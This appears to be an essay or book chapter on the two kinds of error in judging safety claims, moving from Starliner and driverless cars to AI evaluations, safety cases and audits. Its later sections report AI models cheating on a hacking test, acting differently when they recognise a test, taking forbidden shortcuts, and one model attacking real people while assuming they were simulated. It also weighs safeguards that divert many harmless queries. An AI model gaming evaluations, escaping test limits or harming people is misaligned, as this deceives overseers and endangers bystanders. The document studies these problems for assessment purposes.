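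Evidence from accepted systems can also mislead. Together, the 505 good systems would fail about 2.6 times a year, while the two bad ones would fail about once in ten years. Most failures would come from systems whose claims were true, so a regulator who treated each failure as proof of a wrong acceptance would withdraw many good systems. Repeated failures of the same system are much stronger evidence that it was wrongly accepted.

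To find wrong rejections, a regulator could retest a random sample of rejected systems or study how they performed in countries that accepted them. An owner could also connect a rejected shutdown system to the plant's sensors but not its valves, and engineers could compare its signals with those of the system in use. This would not test whether the rejected system's own valves close.

### Starliner's return without its crew

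In an unusual decision, NASA rejected a safety claim about Boeing's Starliner spacecraft and then flew it anyway, without people on board. Starliner had taken off on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a one- or two-week visit to the International Space Station. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five thrusters failed as the spacecraft approached the station. For a short time it could not fully control its movement, but four of the thrusters recovered and it docked.

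Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed test flights. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA's later investigation found that the agency had accepted the risk of further thruster problems without resolving the overheating concerns behind them. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped before reaching the direct cause. The earlier failures were a warning, but they could have corrected the decision to launch a crew only if someone had investigated them properly.

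After tests in space and on the ground, NASA (2024) decided on 24 August to bring Starliner back empty, citing uncertainty and a lack of agreement among experts. Steve Stich, the programme's manager, said that a crewed return needed "a higher level of certainty". NASA had not shown that Starliner would kill its crew, but it could bring the two astronauts home in another spacecraft, SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Wrongly rejecting a crewed return would mainly mean months of extra time in orbit and disruption to other missions, while wrongly accepting one might have killed both astronauts. The empty flight also let engineers collect more data.

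Starliner landed safely in September 2024, and Stich called it a "bullseye landing", The Space Review reported. One safe landing is only weak evidence that NASA had rejected a true claim. Suppose somebody was 80% confident that the chance of a fatal failure during the return was at most one in 1,000, and thought it would otherwise be one in 20. A safe landing would raise that confidence to only about 81%.

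The details of the flight were more informative. A thruster on the crew capsule failed during the descent, which left no backup for control in one direction. According to The Space Review, NASA's investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew". SpaceQ's *starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement to withstand two faults during the engine firing that brings the spacecraft out of orbit. The flaw dated from early in development, but engineers found it only shortly before the crewed launch.

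These findings support NASA's decision because they show that Starliner did not meet one of the agency's stated requirements, so a claim that it met them all was false. They do not establish the probability that a crew would have died. Spacecraft carry spare thrusters because some may fail, and Starliner's remaining thruster worked.

In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and said that work on the technical causes was continuing. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, criticises the agency for taking 21 months to make this classification. The auditors also found that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*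 (2026).

Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that NASA and Boeing plan another uncrewed flight in December 2026 or January 2027. Controllers will work the thrusters hard to test the repairs, and a faster recorder will measure the thrusters' performance. If the flight goes well, the next crew could launch in mid-2028.

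## The two errors in judging AI systems

Engineers can write down what counts as a failure of a chemical plant's shutdown system, but this is much harder for systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as driverless cars and the large language models behind chatbots. A driverless car should stop for pedestrians, but nobody can specify in advance how it should treat every person standing near a kerb. If two assessors disagree about whether a needless stop is a failure, they can watch the same drive and reach opposite conclusions about the safety claim.

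Learned systems and their surroundings also change quickly, because developers retrain the systems and users connect them to new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion about a leading AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Someone relying on an outdated result may accept a safety claim that is no longer true, or reject one that became true when the developer fixed a fault.

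The error rates of the no-failure test hold only if the tester can draw demands at random from real use. A new general-purpose model has no record of real use, and people invent new uses after its release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation. Developers therefore rely on a limited set of tests and observations, and hope the results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

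### Driverless cars

For driverless cars there is at least a natural standard of comparison, the human driver. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, two researchers at this American institute, built to estimate the cost of delay. They compared selling the cars as soon as they were slightly safer than people with waiting until they were nearly perfect. One pair of scenarios gave these results:

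| | Sell early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sales begin | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, only five years before cars go on sale in the late scenario. Most of the 520,000-life difference therefore comes from the earlier start. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about sales, improvements and the amount of driving. Selling early saved more lives over the long term in all of them and over the near term in most.

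The forecast started in 2020, when nobody could buy a driverless car. It also left out assurance risk, because it assumed that the early cars were 10% safer. A regulator would have to decide whether to believe that, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell. She also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

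The policy that saves the most lives in RAND's model depends on the claim that a car is 10% safer than a human driver, which is the hardest claim to establish. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, roughly one for every 85 million miles driven. A regulator would need to see about 400 million miles without a death to have only a 1% chance of accepting a car that is no safer than a human driver. If the regulator also wanted at most a 1% chance of rejecting a safer car, it would need about a billion miles for a car that was 90% safer and about 175 billion for one that was 10% safer.

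Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. But a fair comparison needs data on human drivers on the same kinds of road, in the same weather and at the same times of day. People often don't report minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. A fleet might also have fewer minor crashes than human drivers without having fewer fatal ones. After each software update, miles driven on the earlier version may no longer be valid evidence of the fleet's safety.

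### Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The developer of a general-purpose model may argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Steve Barrett and colleagues examine such an "inability" argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The argument's top claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This claim rests on two others: that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks "in any realistic setting", even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A developer whose model does have the ability must argue instead that safeguards control it or that the model can be trusted not to misuse it.

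The phrase "in any realistic setting" covers far more than any set of tests. In some realistic settings, skilled people spend months on a task and give the model better tools than the testers did. If the testers allow too little time or write poor instructions, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, and the developer may accept a false claim. A failed attempt is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have succeeded under the same conditions.

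Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once set a model a hacking problem that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's test systems. If it had found an answer there, testers who looked only at the score would have credited it with solving the problem. AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating, but treats its count of cases as a minimum.

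### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. A model reaches the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use them. A model needs stronger protection unless Anthropic has determined that it is far enough below that threshold. The company could show this for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Opus 4 did clearly better on related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

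Anthropic thus withheld judgement on whether Opus 4 lacked the capability, but accepted that the model was safe enough with safeguards. Separate AI programs called classifiers check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's files from theft. The safeguards blocked some legitimate questions and required a "moderate" amount of extra computing. To reduce the number of legitimate questions blocked, Anthropic exempted some organisations it had vetted.

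Later evidence on whether models of that period gave dangerous help is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing viruses. Those with access to language models did not complete substantially more of the work. The models multiplied success in a typical task by an estimated 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit. This range is too wide to show that the help was negligible.

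*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found much larger gains in work done on a computer. Novices with access to several leading models outperformed novices without access on seven of eight sets of tasks, and outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. Laboratory work needs manual skill as well as knowledge, which may explain the difference between the studies.

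Neither study settles whether Opus 4 had reached Anthropic's threshold. The decision could still have been right, because that depends on the evidence available in May 2025 and on how bad each error would have been. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 1,000 times as bad as adding needless safeguards to a harmless one, the safeguards were worthwhile unless Anthropic was at least 99.9% sure that the model was harmless.

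In 2026 such precautions became more noticeable to ordinary users. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cover biology, hacking and the development of advanced AI. When they are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that this happened with about 5% of ordinary queries. If one query in 100,000 were a serious attempt at misuse and the safeguards caught 95% of these, then out of 10 million queries they would stop 95 dangerous ones and divert about 500,000 harmless ones. This would be worthwhile only if answering a dangerous query did over 5,000 times as much harm as diverting a harmless one. Mowshowitz argues that users should instead compare Fable 5 with what they would otherwise have had, because Anthropic would not have released so capable a model without the safeguards and the older model would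 have answered every query.

In a close parallel to the Opus 4 decision, Google's October 2026 safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon could not rule out that the model had reached various danger thresholds, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements, which include safety cases, slow its releases. When nobody outside the company can use a model, there is no public record to show whether the delay was necessary, as with a rejected shutdown system.

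With a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI acted on a positive finding rather than on doubt. It determined that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It released the model with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous capability, the decision to release it depends on claims about the safeguards, which also need evidence.

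### Confidence in AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the confidence an inability argument deserves. They applied two methods from Assurance 2.0 to a small part of the cyberattack case with seven components. One method multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. With either method, 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in every component. If assessors were only 95% sure of each component, multiplying would give about 70% for the whole. A full safety case has many more components. With 50, each would need about 99.9% to reach 95% overall.

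These figures hold only if the components are independent and a single false one makes the argument fail. Barrett and colleagues note that an argument that supports the same claim in several different ways might do better. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the multiplication for general use, but it is still a useful warning about long arguments in which every step has to hold.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating confidence in each component with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Language models take the place of the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, but models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes, so a reproducible estimate could still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues also want outside critics to look for flaws in the argument, and suggest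 prioritizing doubts by how likely each is to be true, how much it would matter and how much work it would take to resolve.

Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers have no equivalent of the aviation software standard and must decide for themselves how much assurance work is enough. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' claims, and they define four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit can be trusted. Level 1 matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

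Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels rate the evidence rather than the system, so auditors at level 2 could justifiably conclude that a model is dangerous. To deal with rapid change, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true.

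### When a model suspects a test

If a language model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use, a favourable result is weaker evidence of safety. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

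Assessors can consider the possibility that an unsafe model recognised the test and hid its faults, without believing or acting on that possibility. The more often unsafe models would do this, the weaker the evidence from a pass. In the earlier example of a searching test, a pass raised confidence from 80% to 97% because only 10% of unsafe systems passed. If unsafe models recognised the test half the time and then always behaved well, a pass would raise confidence only to 87%. If they recognised it 96% of the time, a pass would leave confidence at about 80%, and the test would be worthless.

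There is some evidence that a recent model behaves better when told what the testers are measuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task measured behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

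Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable cases from real use. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A regulator who relied on the test alone might therefore reject a true safety claim.

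The results seem to depend on what the models inferred the test was for. Those that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, Infobae reports. Those that inferred it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the genuine warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Naming the right or wrong purpose changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also revealed the purpose of the test.

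The six models are a small sample, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. But according to OpenAI, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so the test could still help to rank models even though its estimates of how often each would fail were inaccurate.

Assessors therefore need to know how common awareness of being tested is, how much it changes behaviour, and in which direction. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about the size and direction of the effect. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and found signs that awareness of the test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. That figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse.

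The same weakness can affect several supporting arguments at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe hidden faults in its models' aims are very unlikely, citing experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones, among other reasons. These look like the varied lines of support that Barrett and colleagues recommend, but both kinds of evidence would be weaker if models have long been better at recognising tests than anyone realised. The report lists this possibility among its limitations.

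Bad behaviour in a test needs different treatment. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. This is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. A test may exaggerate how often a model misbehaves, but an assessor who dismisses every bad result as a product of the test accepts an unchecked claim about real use.

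### The burden of proof

When tests are this hard to interpret, much depends on whether a developer must show that a model is safe or a critic must show that it is dangerous. In Kaivanto's model, the less reliably a study distinguishes harmful technologies from harmless ones, the more the decision depends on the expected losses from the two errors.

The case for placing the burden on developers is strongest where harm is irreversible. A company can switch off an online service, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or undo an epidemic. Shrader-Frechette's reasons for putting the public's risk first also apply to AI developers, who know the most about their models and profit from releasing them. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the poor record of self-checking in other industries.

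The opposing argument is that nobody can prove that a system lacks a capability, so a regulator who demanded near certainty would reject almost every true safety claim. Those harmed would include people killed in crashes that driverless cars would have avoided, and medical researchers whose questions a safeguard wrongly blocked.

Both arguments are sound, but they do not apply equally to every system. A driverless car's crashes usually harm a few people at a time and leave records, so a regulator can allow a small fleet, watch the results and withdraw it if necessary. The regulator can therefore reasonably accept the first cars on weaker evidence. Misuse of a model to make a biological weapon could kill a great many people before anyone learned that the safety claim was false, and a period without an attack would be little evidence that the model was safe. A model that led to such an attack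 once every 30 years on average would still have a 97% chance of causing none in its first year. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence before releasing such a model without safeguards, especially if people can download it.

Restrictions need justification too. A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution can measure how many legitimate requests they block and keep investigating whether the danger is real. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it promised to keep testing the model and said it might remove the extra safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold.
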